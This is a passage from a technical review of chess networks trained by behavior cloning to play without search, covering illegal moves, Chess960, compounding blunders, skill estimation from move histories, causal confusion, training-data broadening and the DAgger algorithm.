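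Small rates of illegal moves add up over a game. The network's moves were legal 99.92% of the time in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde. If illegal moves are independent, at least one would occur in 3% of 40-move games in standard chess, 23% in Chess960 and 81% in Horde. A program without a rule checker would attempt an illegal move in Chess960 games fairly often, even though fewer than 1% of its moves there are illegal.

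### Nearly equal ratings on Lichess

On Lichess, the gap between the two forms of chess seemed to disappear. The same network was rated 1550 in standard bullet chess, where each player has very little time, and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because Chess960 also weakens human opponents, who rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games.

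This is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. Each rating is based on 100 games and has an uncertainty of about 50 points, and the network faced very different opponents in standard chess and Chess960. Its opponents were human in 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and their average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. The network lost 35% of its standard games and 63% of its Chess960 games.

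The Chess960 rating of 1571 is also hard to reconcile with the results behind it. By the usual Elo formula, a player who scores 30% against opponents rated 2041 is performing at about 1890. The opponents' strengths may have varied widely, or the rating may not have settled yet. In either case, the two Lichess ratings don't show that the network plays both games equally well. The tournament used the same opponents for both games, so its result deserves more weight.

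In an earlier test by Ruoss and colleagues, their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, also did worse in Chess960. Its Lichess rating against other programs was 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960. This drop of more than 500 points is about twice what Mészáros and colleagues found in their tournament, but the two results aren't directly comparable, since the smaller network predicted move values and had to play its own openings. Most of its opponents presumably searched, so the change wouldn't have weakened their play much, which fits the explanation Mészáros and colleagues give.

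Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), looked for a cause inside the largest of Ruoss and colleagues' networks. They used standard positions to train probes (simple classifiers that take the network's internal activations as input) to detect six chess concepts, such as a strong outpost for a knight. The probes were less accurate on 240 Chess960 positions. In the abstract, the researchers report a drop of 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns.

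However, the paper's own results show drops of 1.5 to 12 percentage points, with an average of about 8. Part of the drop may come from the probes, which were also trained on standard positions. A probe can fail on a new kind of board even if the network still represents the concept in a slightly different form. The study didn't measure the quality of the network's moves, so it can't explain the fall in playing strength.

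### Repetitions and aimless play in won positions

Some failures appear only over a whole game and have little to do with unfamiliar positions. Ruoss and colleagues describe two in networks that predict move values, but the causes apply equally to networks trained to imitate moves from the board alone.

The network doesn't receive the move history, so it fails to avoid draws by repetition. Ruoss and colleagues added a partial fix. Before each move, their program checks whether the move would complete a repetition and, if it would, sets the move's estimated win probability to 50%. The program still can't detect a repetition several moves ahead, so an opponent can force one.

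Mészáros and colleagues saw the same weakness in their cloned network. It drew 41% of its standard bullet games on Lichess, but only 5% of its games in the standard tournament. They attribute the difference to Stockfish's ability to notice and avoid repetitions. That makes sense when Stockfish is ahead, but a losing player should prefer a draw.

The second failure is aimless switching between plans in completely won positions. In a game against a human rated 2145, the 9-million-parameter network could force checkmate in three moves but played a different check that led to mate in five. Both moves had an estimated win probability of 100%, so the estimates gave no basis for choosing the faster one.

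This problem starts in the labels, because Ruoss and colleagues converted all forced mates to a win probability of 100% when they built ChessBench, even though Stockfish reports how many moves away a forced mate is. They also broke ties between the best moves arbitrarily, so a cloned network learns from an expert that doesn't always take the shortest route to mate, even in positions that are common in its training data.

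Delay in finishing a won game adds risk because each extra move is another chance to make a mistake. If a network has a 1% chance per move of throwing away a win, the total risk is about 5% over five moves and 33% over 40. To prevent such delays, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network and Stockfish both gave all five a win probability above 99%. Their reported ratings therefore include some help from Stockfish's search in finishing won games.

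### Games that end in resignation

Cloned networks may also finish games weakly because the training games stop too soon. Chess players often resign when they see they will lose, so the data may contain too few positions from the last stage of a won game. A cloned network would then have little training in checkmating an opponent who plays on.

Data sets of human games commonly include games that ended by resignation or because a player ran out of time. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) describes a network for crazyhouse, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Its main training set of 569,537 games by strong Lichess players included such games. In some of them, a player in a lost position gave check after check to make the opponent's clock run out. Networks that copy human moves may learn to do this too. ChessBench's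 labels avoid this problem because they come from Stockfish, but Stockfish can't label positions that the players never reached.

Nobody appears to have measured how much resignations weaken a move-imitation network's endgame. The nearest evidence comes from a program that learned by self-play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) left the last part of very long games out of the main training targets, so that noisy positions wouldn't dominate the data, and gave those positions less search. The program then often failed to convert winning positions before the game reached its maximum length. At the worst point, between 27% and 32% of games reached this limit.

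The network learned from the unreliable results of unfinished games, which made it worse at finishing later ones. The program recovered after the developers restored the missing positions. But they changed several other settings at about the same time, including the rules for resigning, so they couldn't tell how much each change contributed.

A network trained on a fixed set of human games can't enter this spiral, because its failures don't create new training data. Missing endgames could still hurt it, but probably less in data from amateurs, who often play on until checkmate. The effect of missing endgames is also hard to separate from that of the tied labels in ChessBench. One experiment would let Stockfish play the resigned games out to mate and add those positions to the training set. Another would keep the same positions but always label the fastest mate. If only the first change helped,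 resignations would be the more likely cause.

### Stronger against humans than against programs

Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated almost 600 points higher against humans (2895) than against other programs (2299). They give three possible explanations: humans resign games the network might fail to finish, the two rating scales differ because humans and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

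Ratings against humans and ratings against programs are probably on different scales. The version of Stockfish that the network learned from was rated 2713 against programs, about 400 points above the network. The network was rated 2895 against humans. If Stockfish would do at least as well against them, its two ratings would also differ by at least 180 points. That much of the network's gap is probably unrelated to its weaknesses.

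Resignations are unlikely to account for most of the rest, because Stockfish was already helping the network finish its clearest wins. That leaves tactical mistakes, and the strong players who reviewed the network's games found examples of humans failing to punish them. In one game, the network gave up a piece to expose a human opponent's king. According to Stockfish, the sacrifice was unsound, but refuting it required very precise play. The opponent blundered six moves later and lost.

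In another game, which the network also won, it captured a knight with its rook, giving up the more valuable piece. The network evaluated its position as better, but Stockfish did not, and neither did the network when it next evaluated the board. Looking one move further ahead might have prevented the mistake.

The network could recover from both mistakes against humans. A program that calculates well would have been much more likely to punish them, as happened when the network lost its bishop on h3. But the reviewers chose these games to illustrate a style of play. They didn't count how often the network made such mistakes against each kind of opponent, or how often the mistakes went unpunished, so the size of this effect is unknown.

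### After the first blunder

The evidence so far shows that networks can play worse in unfamiliar positions and sometimes blunder in familiar ones. Errors compound only if a network's own blunders also make further blunders more likely. No one seems to have measured whether this happens in chess networks that see only the board.

The reviewers found that most losses to programs came down to a single blunder, but this could reflect how blunders are defined rather than whether bad moves come in chains. A blunder is usually defined as a move that lowers the player's win probability by at least ten percentage points. Under the Lichess formula, a player who is six pawns behind has a win probability of 9.9%, so they can't commit a blunder from there, however badly they play. The measured blunder rate could therefore fall after the first blunder even in a network whose play has collapsed.

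The count could also be wrong in the other direction. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that how often humans blunder depends on the difficulty of the position, as well as on their skill and the time they have. One measure of difficulty is the share of available moves that are blunders. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained networks to predict whether a human was about to blunder, and the best was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing "no". Some positions are evidently hard for anyone. If a game stays complicated for ten moves, a network may blunder twice because the positions are hard, without the first blunder causing the second.

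A fair test would compare the network's blunder rate in positions where it has just blundered but can still save the game with its rate in positions from human games that are equally difficult and equally bad for the player. A higher rate after its own blunders would suggest covariate shift.

For networks trained on Lichess positions, the effect may well be small. In the standard tournament, only 0.29% of the positions in which Mészáros and colleagues' network had to move were of the kind they had removed from its training data. In the human games behind ChessBench, the share was 0.43%. By this narrow measure, the network's own play led to unfamiliar positions no more often than human play did. Both research groups have released their networks, so anyone with Stockfish could run the fuller test.

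## Networks that read the move history and continue at the level of their mistakes

A network trained on human moves predicts better if it can estimate how strong the player is, because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position. The earlier moves are good evidence of strength, so the right output depends on how well the players have played so far, which isn't true when a network copies Stockfish. Relying on the earlier moves becomes a problem once the network plays its own games. Its blunders become part of the history and look like a weak player's moves, so the natural prediction is more weak moves.

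### Why one blunder predicts another

Suppose 90% of the players in the training data are strong and blunder on 1% of their moves, while the other 10% are weak and blunder on 10% of theirs. Before the game starts, the best estimate of the chance that a given move is a blunder is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. A weak player is ten times as likely to blunder, so by Bayes' rule one blunder multiplies the odds that the player is weak by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9.

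| Blunders so far | Probability that the player is weak | Predicted chance of a blunder on the next move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 53% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 92% | 9.3% |

Good moves lower the estimate, but slowly. A strong player avoids blundering on 99% of moves and a weak player on 90%, so each good move shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.1. It takes about 24 good moves to cancel one blunder.

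Reading the move history doesn't make the network blunder more often overall. If it has learned these probabilities exactly and draws its moves from them, its games contain the same mix of moves as the human games, with an average blunder rate of 1.9%. But its blunders are concentrated in fewer games. About 60% of its 40-move games would contain no blunder, compared with 46% for a network that blundered on 1.9% of moves regardless of the history.

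Continuing at the level of earlier mistakes does harm when those mistakes don't reflect the strength of the player the network is imitating. The network may be imitating a strong player but miss a tactic because it can't calculate as far ahead, or someone else may have made the bad moves before it took over. It then goes on playing like a weak player even though it could play better. A program that always plays the network's most probable move should avoid some of the resulting blunders, because weak players often choose different bad moves in the same position.

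### Evidence that networks estimate skill

Chess-GPT's input contains moves but no ratings, yet Karvonen could estimate White's strength from the network's activations. Linear probes trained on activations from between turns 25 and 35 classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe on the 16-layer network was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the same network with random weights. Some information about strength is therefore easy to extract from the moves, but training made much more of it available to the probe.

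Maia-3 offers indirect evidence. Monroe and colleagues trained a small version that saw only the current position, and it predicted 54.0% of human moves. Adding the previous seven positions raised this to 55.4%, and adding 24 more made no difference. The gain was largest for weak players. Since Maia-3 also receives both players' ratings, the history must contain information that the ratings don't. Monroe and colleagues think this is probably about the individual player, though it could also be about the player's current plan.

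### Random openings and the skill vector

Karvonen also ran the best experiment on whether skill estimates hurt a network's play. It used two versions of Chess-GPT, one with 8 layers and one with 16, trained on the same games. Both played Stockfish at level 0, its weakest setting, which Karvonen rates at about 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves.

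Karvonen also tried to change the networks' estimate of skill directly, using a "skill vector". This is the average of a network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players minus the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding the vector to the activations should make the network predict stronger play, and subtracting it should make the network predict weaker play. The table shows the networks' scores over 5,000 games in each condition, counting a draw as half a win.

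| Network and start | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After a random opening, the 16-layer network's score fell by 53 percentage points, and the skill vector restored half of that. The blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* gives the likely explanation. People who have just played 20 random moves are probably not good at chess, so a network that predicts their next moves should predict bad ones.

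The recovery is strong evidence that the network already had ability it wasn't using, because the vector is the same in every position and so can't contain information about which move is good on a particular board.

Another result fits this explanation but is weaker evidence. When Karvonen applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. But the probe had only two possible outputs and had been trained only on ordinary games, so it might have classified almost any sufficiently strange game as low-skill.

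Random openings that leave one side far ahead can't explain a score of 17%, because they would pull every player's score toward 50%. A follow-up check also found little sign of such a pull between ordinary engines. Stockfish at level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 from the normal start, 81.2% after 20 random moves and 77.9% after 40. Level 15 scored 65.5% against level 9 from the normal start and 72.8% after 20 random moves. The stronger version played White in every game, which may have helped it. These engines also search, so the check gives little evidence of how hard such positions are for a network that doesn't.

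By the usual Elo formula, the 16-layer network lost about 420 rating points after the random opening and recovered about 230 with the vector. The remaining 190 may be the ordinary effect of unfamiliar positions. The board-only network that Mészáros and colleagues tested lost about 240 points in Chess960, although the two tests are too different to compare closely. The intervention may also be too crude to recover everything. If the vector is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the network outputs random characters instead of moves. The blog post concludes that it is hard to say which explanation is right.

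### What this implies for the network's own blunders

Twenty random moves are much stronger evidence of weakness than one blunder in an otherwise sensible game, and the network didn't play them. So the experiment shows that a bad history can lower a network's level of play, but it doesn't show that the network's own blunders usually do.

The games from the normal starting position suggest that the networks lower their level of play only slightly in response to their own mistakes. The 16-layer network must have blundered in many of those games, since it lost or drew a substantial share of them to a weak opponent. If each blunder had pushed it far toward weak play, using the vector to hold its skill estimate high throughout should have helped a lot. Doing so raised the score by only 2.7 points, or 5.2 for the 8-layer network. Side effects of the vector could be hiding a larger benefit, but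 the small gains are still a reason to doubt that skill estimates cause much compounding in ordinary games.

A cleaner test would give the network the same position with two different move histories, one with blunders and one without, and compare its next moves. Any difference would have to come from the history, because the board would be identical.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Skill estimation is one case of a more general problem that Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyze in *Shaking the foundations*. Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model picks a box at random and treats its choice like the expert's, it predicts a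 prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%.

Let θ be the hidden fact, here the location of the prize, and a the action. When the expert acts, the action is evidence about θ, and Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

A model that acts without knowing θ learns nothing about it from its own choice. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's action as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves the probabilities unchanged:

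P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

Only the outcome o that follows should count:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(o | θ, a) P(θ)

In the chess example, θ is whether the player is strong or weak. A network that treated its own blunders as interventions would keep the probability of a weak player at 10%, and the predicted blunder rate would stay at 1.9% instead of rising to 5.7%. If it treated its good moves the same way, they wouldn't lower the probability of a weak player either.

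Ortega and colleagues also trained a model to imitate an expert over many decisions, playing five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but chooses it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and in two of three sample runs it settled on the wrong machine. In one run it chose the same bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won only five times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

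Losing didn't correct the mistake because the loss was weaker evidence than the choice itself. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each other machine 10% of the time, so choosing a machine multiplies the odds that it is the best, relative to any other machine, by six. Losing on it divides those odds by three. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds for the machine that just lost.

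Neither more data nor a larger network solves this problem, because the recordings show what experts who knew θ did after their own actions. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and having the expert supply the right action each time. This resembles DAgger, but it addresses an error that would remain even in a perfect copy of the expert, whereas DAgger becomes less useful as the copy gets closer to perfect.

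The problem shrinks when the network receives the players' ratings, as Maia-3 does, because it then gains less from estimating skill from the moves. The problem may not disappear, since the move history improved Maia-3's predictions even with the ratings available. Labels from a single engine at full strength should remove the skill problem altogether, because the strength of the imitated player then never varies.

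### Copying the previous action

A network with access to the past can also learn the cruder shortcut of repeating the expert's last action. For example, Spencer and colleagues' self-driving car keeps braking once it has braked by mistake. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) demonstrate this shortcut in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with the video games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations. One network saw the normal screen, and the other saw the same screen with the previous action shown as a small number in the corner.

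In Pong, a network shown the previous action as a number predicted the expert's actions better than a network without the number on demonstrations neither had trained on, but it played worse. When the network played, the number showed its own last action instead of an expert's, so relying on the number led it to repeat its mistakes.

This can also happen without an artificial clue. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks learned to drive in Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot, so the exact ratio is unreliable. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a common special case of causal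 confusion.

These results may be partly due to the small scale of the experiments. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained networks of up to 1.2 billion parameters to play 3D video games from more than 8,300 hours of human play. In a simple test problem, more data and deeper networks led to policies that relied more on the real causes of the expert's actions, and they found a similar trend in the large networks. This suggests that scale may reduce copycat behavior, where the screen usually contains the information needed to act well. It doesn't address Ortega and colleagues' argument, which concerns facts the network can't see.

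A chess player can't make the same move twice in a row, because the piece has already left its square. A network can still learn that players usually continue a plan they have started, and so continue a bad plan of its own. It is unclear whether chess networks do this.

### Losing track of the board

A network that receives only moves must also work out the current position from them. An unusual history can disrupt this even if the network doesn't estimate skill.

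Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. They used two existing networks, one trained on championship games and the other on games made of random legal moves. As each network produced a game, the researchers sometimes replaced its move with another legal move, which they call a detour. For random detours, the table shows the share of games in which every move was legal.

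| Chance of a detour at each move | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 99% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% |
| 25% | 1% | 97% |
| 50% | 1% | 99% |

A game of Othello lasts about 60 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about 45% of games contain at least one. With the championship network, 34% of games included an illegal move, so roughly three in four games with a detour went on to include an illegal move. Small departures from familiar play clearly led to errors here, although the errors were illegal moves and not blunders.

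Vafa and colleagues also checked whether the networks allowed the same continuations after two move orders that led to the same board. The network trained on random games nearly always did, but the championship network almost never did. This test is harder to interpret than the detour test, because a move counted as allowed only if the network gave it a probability above 1%. A network that predicts expert moves can give a legal but poor move 1.2% after one move order and 0.8% after the other, and so fail the test even if it had learned the rules perfectly.

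The championship network learned from only about 133,000 games, less than a hundredth as many as the other network, so comparing the two doesn't show that random games teach the rules better than expert games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, varied the amount and kind of data in chess and found that the amount matters a great deal. They started each game with ten moves from the training data, then had the network play Black against an opponent who chose random legal moves. A network trained on 500,000 high-quality games made an illegal move in 82% of its games. The figure was only 11% for one trained on Karvonen's 16 million Lichess games and 67% for one trained on ten million random games. The last network's games may have lasted longer, giving it more chances to fail, but random data clearly had no general advantage.

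The Lichess network was less reliable after unfamiliar openings. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test after 20, 40 and 60 random moves, counting both players' moves. They also ran a version in which the network chose White's moves from the legal ones.

| Opening | Games with an illegal move, random opponent | Games with an illegal move, network chooses for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves from the training data | 10.7% | 28.7% |
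| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 24.4% |
| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 35.1% |

Against a random opponent, the failure rate rose steadily with the length of the random opening. When the network chose the moves for both sides, the rate fell after 20 random moves and was only modestly higher after 60. This may be because more sensible play returns the game to familiar kinds of positions, while a random opponent keeps moving it away from them.

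Balogh and Jelasity's results suggest that illegal moves explain little of the half of the loss that Karvonen's skill vector didn't recover. Karvonen's games also began with 20 random moves, but the opponent was Stockfish, which plays more sensibly than a random opponent even at level 0. The network could still represent the board slightly wrongly and choose poor but legal moves, which Balogh and Jelasity's test wouldn't detect.

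## Broadening a fixed training set

The simplest remedy for unfamiliar positions is to add some to the training set. This doesn't require the network to play any games, but someone has to guess in advance which positions it will need.

### Early networks for driving and backgammon

Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes ALVINN, a network that learned to steer a converted van from less than five minutes of human driving. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of getting back there. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) recount in *DART* that the vehicle would drift toward the edge of the road and fail to recover. Pomerleau solved this by making synthetic examples of recovery. A program shifted the camera images so that the van appeared off-center, and adjusted the steering label to bring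 it back.

The same approach works for other rare events if someone knows what they look like. A four-minute training drive includes few or no passing cars. Pomerleau (1992) reports in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* that a network could steer erratically when a car passed. A network trained on two miles of highway, plus modeled examples of such events, drove itself for 21.2 miles.

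In driving, simple geometry gives the right correction. Chess has no such formula, so an expert or an engine has to label every made-up position.

Tesauro and Sejnowski (1989), in *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, built their training set from 3,202 positions. For each position and dice roll, Tesauro, a strong player, scored some of the legal moves from −100 to +100. In play, the program chose the move the network scored highest. The training set had to include bad moves, which expert commentary rarely mentions, because without them the network would tend to score every move as good.

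Tesauro and Sejnowski made about 150 of the positions by hand to correct particular kinds of mistakes. In one position, the network was far behind and probably had its last chance to hit an exposed enemy piece and send it back, but it chose a move that strengthened its own side of the board. Adding a low score for that move didn't help, because the training set contained so many positions in which similar moves were right. The network learned the exception only after they added about 20 examples of the same kind. Tesauro and Sejnowski argue that such examples would hardly ever come up in ordinary games, since players rarely have to choose between a hit and a very good quiet move.

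Even with these additions, the network had serious gaps. *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* describes a 20-game match that a version of the network won 11–9 against Tesauro. It made potentially fatal blunders in nine of those games and won five of the nine by luck. The paper estimates that it would normally win only 35–40% of its games against experts. The number of training positions doesn't seem to have been the main limit. A network trained on half as many beat a commercial program in 58% of games, compared with 57% for the same design trained on the full set.

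About 800 of the 3,202 positions came from games the network itself had played. Tesauro and Sejnowski picked them because the network had handled them badly, then scored the moves. This part of their procedure was already a form of relabeling.

### Random moves

Random moves produce unfamiliar positions without anyone having to design them. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) used random moves to train a chess engine's evaluation network, which estimates how good a position is. Lai took 5 million positions from computer games and made one random legal move in each. The engine then played itself for 12 moves from each resulting position, and the network learned to bring its evaluation of that position closer to the engine's later evaluations.

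The random moves created positions in which one side was far ahead. These are rare in good games but common inside a search, which tries bad moves as well as good ones. Stockfish's evaluation network, which according to Ruoss and colleagues learned from an earlier version's evaluations, also has to evaluate such positions.

Giraffe's random moves came before self-play, so no outside expert labeled the resulting positions. For a move-imitation network, an engine could label the position after the random move. But if White makes the random move, Black moves next, so the label shows how to punish a mistake. For the label to show how White should play on after its own mistake, the game has to continue for at least one more move before the engine labels the position.

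One random move produces positions that are one arbitrary mistake away from good play. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so any particular tempting mistake, such as capturing a pawn that is a trap, comes up only about once in 35 tries. A trained network would never play many of the others. A single random move also can't produce positions that take a long series of mistakes to reach. Lai left out the strangest positions, such as those with three queens on each side, because they almost never occur in real games.

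Giraffe's second network was closer to move imitation, since it estimated how likely each move was to be the best. Lai sampled 5 million positions from inside the engine's searches and labeled each with the move the engine chose after a further search. The network's first choice matched the engine's 46% of the time, and its top three included the engine's move 70% of the time. Positions from inside a search can be several mistakes away from a real game, so they cover a wider range than positions reached by adding a single random move. But a search also tries many moves that neither player would make, so much of the extra coverage may not help in actual games.

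### Noise in the expert's play

Laskey and colleagues add the mistakes while the expert is still acting. The expert chooses an action, but the program sometimes carries out a different one, and the expert has to respond to the result. The label is always the action the expert intended, so the learner copies the recovery and not the mistake.

Their algorithm, DART, matches the noise to the learner's own errors. Let p be the distribution of complete runs by the expert with noise, and q the distribution of runs by the learner. If each step has an error between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total error under p and under q differs by at most

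T √(½ KL(q, p))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly p predicts runs drawn from q. Without noise, an expert who always takes the same action in a given state never makes the learner's mistakes. Those runs then have zero probability under p, and the divergence is infinite. Noise that can produce any action makes it finite.

For a game with K possible actions, suppose the program replaces the expert's action with probability ε, choosing equally among the other K − 1. If the learner disagrees with the expert on D of T steps, the log-probability of the learner's choices under the noisy expert is

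D log(ε / (K − 1)) + (T − D) log(1 − ε)

This is highest at ε = D/T, so the best noise rate is the rate of disagreement. The final learner doesn't exist while the data are being collected, so DART works in rounds. It records some demonstrations, trains a learner, measures the disagreement, adjusts the noise and records more. It measures disagreement on the expert's runs, so the learner never has to act.

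This formula gives far too much noise if applied literally to chess. The small cloned network that Ruoss and colleagues trained disagreed with Stockfish on 43% of moves, so Stockfish would have to make about 17 random moves in a 40-move game. Most of those random moves would be harmful, unlike most of the network's disagreements with Stockfish. Matching the network's blunder rate would make more sense. A rate of 1% would mean one bad move every two or three games. Drawing the bad moves from the network's probabilities would also make them more like its real mistakes.

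DART worked well in robotics. On four simulated bodies that had to move forward without falling, it did as well as DAgger, which trains on the learner's own runs, while plain cloning fell short on two of the four. On the humanoid body, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran to collect data scored more than 80% below the expert. Noise of a fixed strength, not matched to the learner's errors, did poorly.

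In a second test, four people taught a robot to push objects aside and reach a bottle. The robot succeeded 79% of the time with DART and 49% with plain cloning, from the same number of demonstrations. Doubling the target noise level reduced DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because the noise made it harder for people to demonstrate the task well. Noise wouldn't make labelling harder for a game engine that labels each board afresh.

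DART mainly covers positions that follow an isolated mistake, because the expert goes straight back to playing well. If noise replaces 5% of a player's moves independently, all three moves in a given run of three are replaced about once in 8,000 times. A network whose error rate rises after its first mistake would make three mistakes in a row far more often, so DART provides the least coverage of positions where errors have compounded the most.

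Recovery also means something different in chess than in robotics. A robot can usually return to the path the expert demonstrated, and *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the training loss that encourages the robot to do so. A chess player who loses a bishop can't put it back, so the noisy games have to show how to play a bishop down, perhaps for the rest of the game.

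Noise might have another benefit for networks that read the move history. The program makes the blunders in these games, not the expert, so strong moves follow them, unlike in ordinary human games. A network trained on enough of these games should learn not to play worse after a mistake. Karvonen's random-opening test would be a good way to check this.

### Scoring every legal move

Cloning doesn't teach a network how bad the moves that weren't played are. Training on action values does, because each one gives the win probability after a particular move. In ChessBench, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish score every legal move, which produced about 29 labels per position.

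Of three networks with 9 million parameters each, one learned action values, one learned state values (the win probability of a position as a whole), and one learned to imitate Stockfish's moves. The table shows their results after training on positions from the same million games. The last column gives their relative ratings from a separate test, in which each network trained on 40 million labels.

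| Training target | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish | Relative rating, same games | Relative rating, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Cloning | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network beat the state-value network because it had more labels, since its lead disappeared when both had the same number. The cloned network remained as far behind the state-value network as before, so the number of labels doesn't explain why it was weaker. It was also much worse at ranking moves, with a correlation of only 0.116 with Stockfish's ranking, compared with 0.259 for the action-value network.

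Ruoss and colleagues' results for other programs cast some doubt on their idea that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the rating gap. AlphaZero's policy network learned from its search's probabilities for all moves, but without search it was rated 1777 in their tournament, compared with 1992 for AlphaZero's value network. Leela's policy network was rated 2292 and its value network 2418.

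Part of the difference probably comes from how the programs use these networks. To choose a move with a value network, the program evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best, which amounts to a search one move deep. A policy network chooses a move from the current board in a single pass. For AlphaZero, the value network took 127 milliseconds per move and the policy network took 4.5. The networks being compared therefore differ in computation per move as well as in the information in their training labels.

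Action values also broaden the training set, because the value of a move is the value of the position it leads to. Scoring every legal move therefore covers every position one move away from the human games, including positions that follow blunders none of the players made. Lai's random moves reached such positions only by chance. But the labels give only the values of these positions, not the moves to play in them, so a network can learn that a capture loses a bishop without seeing an example of how to play on afterwards.

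This extra coverage doesn't extend to games that begin from unusual positions. The 9-million-parameter network had learned action values for every legal move, but it still lost more than 500 rating points in Chess960.

### Repeated positions and amateur games

A training set can also become broader without any new positions. Games start from the same position and often follow popular openings, so a few positions recur often. Ruoss and colleagues removed the duplicates. When they instead sampled positions as often as they occurred in the original games, the share of puzzles solved fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, a larger drop than from switching from action values to cloning. They attribute the fall to the loss of variety, which fits Tesauro and Sejnowski's observation that networks overlearn common situations and neglect rare ones.

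Lin, Shu and Chen (2024), in *Mastering Chinese Chess AI(Xiangqi) Without Search*, used a formula that made positions at the end of a game almost three times as likely to enter training as positions at the start. This improved the network's accuracy, especially in the middle and late stages.

The choice of players may matter even more. Suppose, as a made-up example, that both players blunder on 5% of their moves. Then 87% of games contain at least one blunder by move 20, and the later positions show what happens next. If they blunder on only 0.5% of their moves, 18% of games contain one by then. This is why a million amateur games contain far more positions with a lost piece or an exposed king than a million games between strong engines.

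Amateur games have two advantages over random moves. They contain mistakes that real players make, and the players usually play on for many moves afterwards, so the data include positions that follow several mistakes by both sides. But amateurs' moves are poor examples to copy. Engine labels like ChessBench's solve this problem.

Lin and colleagues combined both kinds of data for Chinese chess. They used about five million records from the top 10% of players, labeled with the players' own moves, and ten million positions from players of all levels, labeled by a search program. They added the second set to help the network generalize. The network ranked in the top 3% of human players before any further training. They didn't train a network without the second set, so its contribution is unknown.

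The recent evidence on variety has a similar weakness. Balogh and Jelasity's network trained on Lichess games made far fewer illegal moves than one trained on high-quality games, but it was also trained on 32 times as many games. A better experiment would take equal numbers of positions from amateur and master games, label both sets with the same engine, train a network on each, and compare how often the two networks blunder in positions where a player has just made a mistake.

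Even a very large collection of amateur games may not contain the positions a strong network gets into. When an amateur loses a bishop, the rest of the position often has weaknesses too, and the opponent may soon give something back. A strong network may lose a bishop to a single tactical oversight in an otherwise excellent position, against a strong opponent who won't give anything back. The best moves in these positions can be quite different, even though both players are a bishop down.

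## Relabeling the network's own positions with an engine

In relabeling, the network plays games and an expert labels the positions that arise. This avoids having to guess which positions the network will need, as one must when adding positions to a fixed training set. The standard algorithm is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), by Ross and colleagues.

### The algorithm

DAgger keeps one growing data set and repeats the same round N times. Round i has five steps:

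1. Form a mixed policy that plays the expert's move with probability βᵢ and the current network's move otherwise.
2. Play some games with this mixed policy.
3. Ask the expert for the right move in every position those games reached, whoever moved there.
4. Add these positions and moves to the data set.
5. Train the next network on the whole data set.

After the last round, the algorithm returns whichever network did best in a validation test, which may not be the newest.

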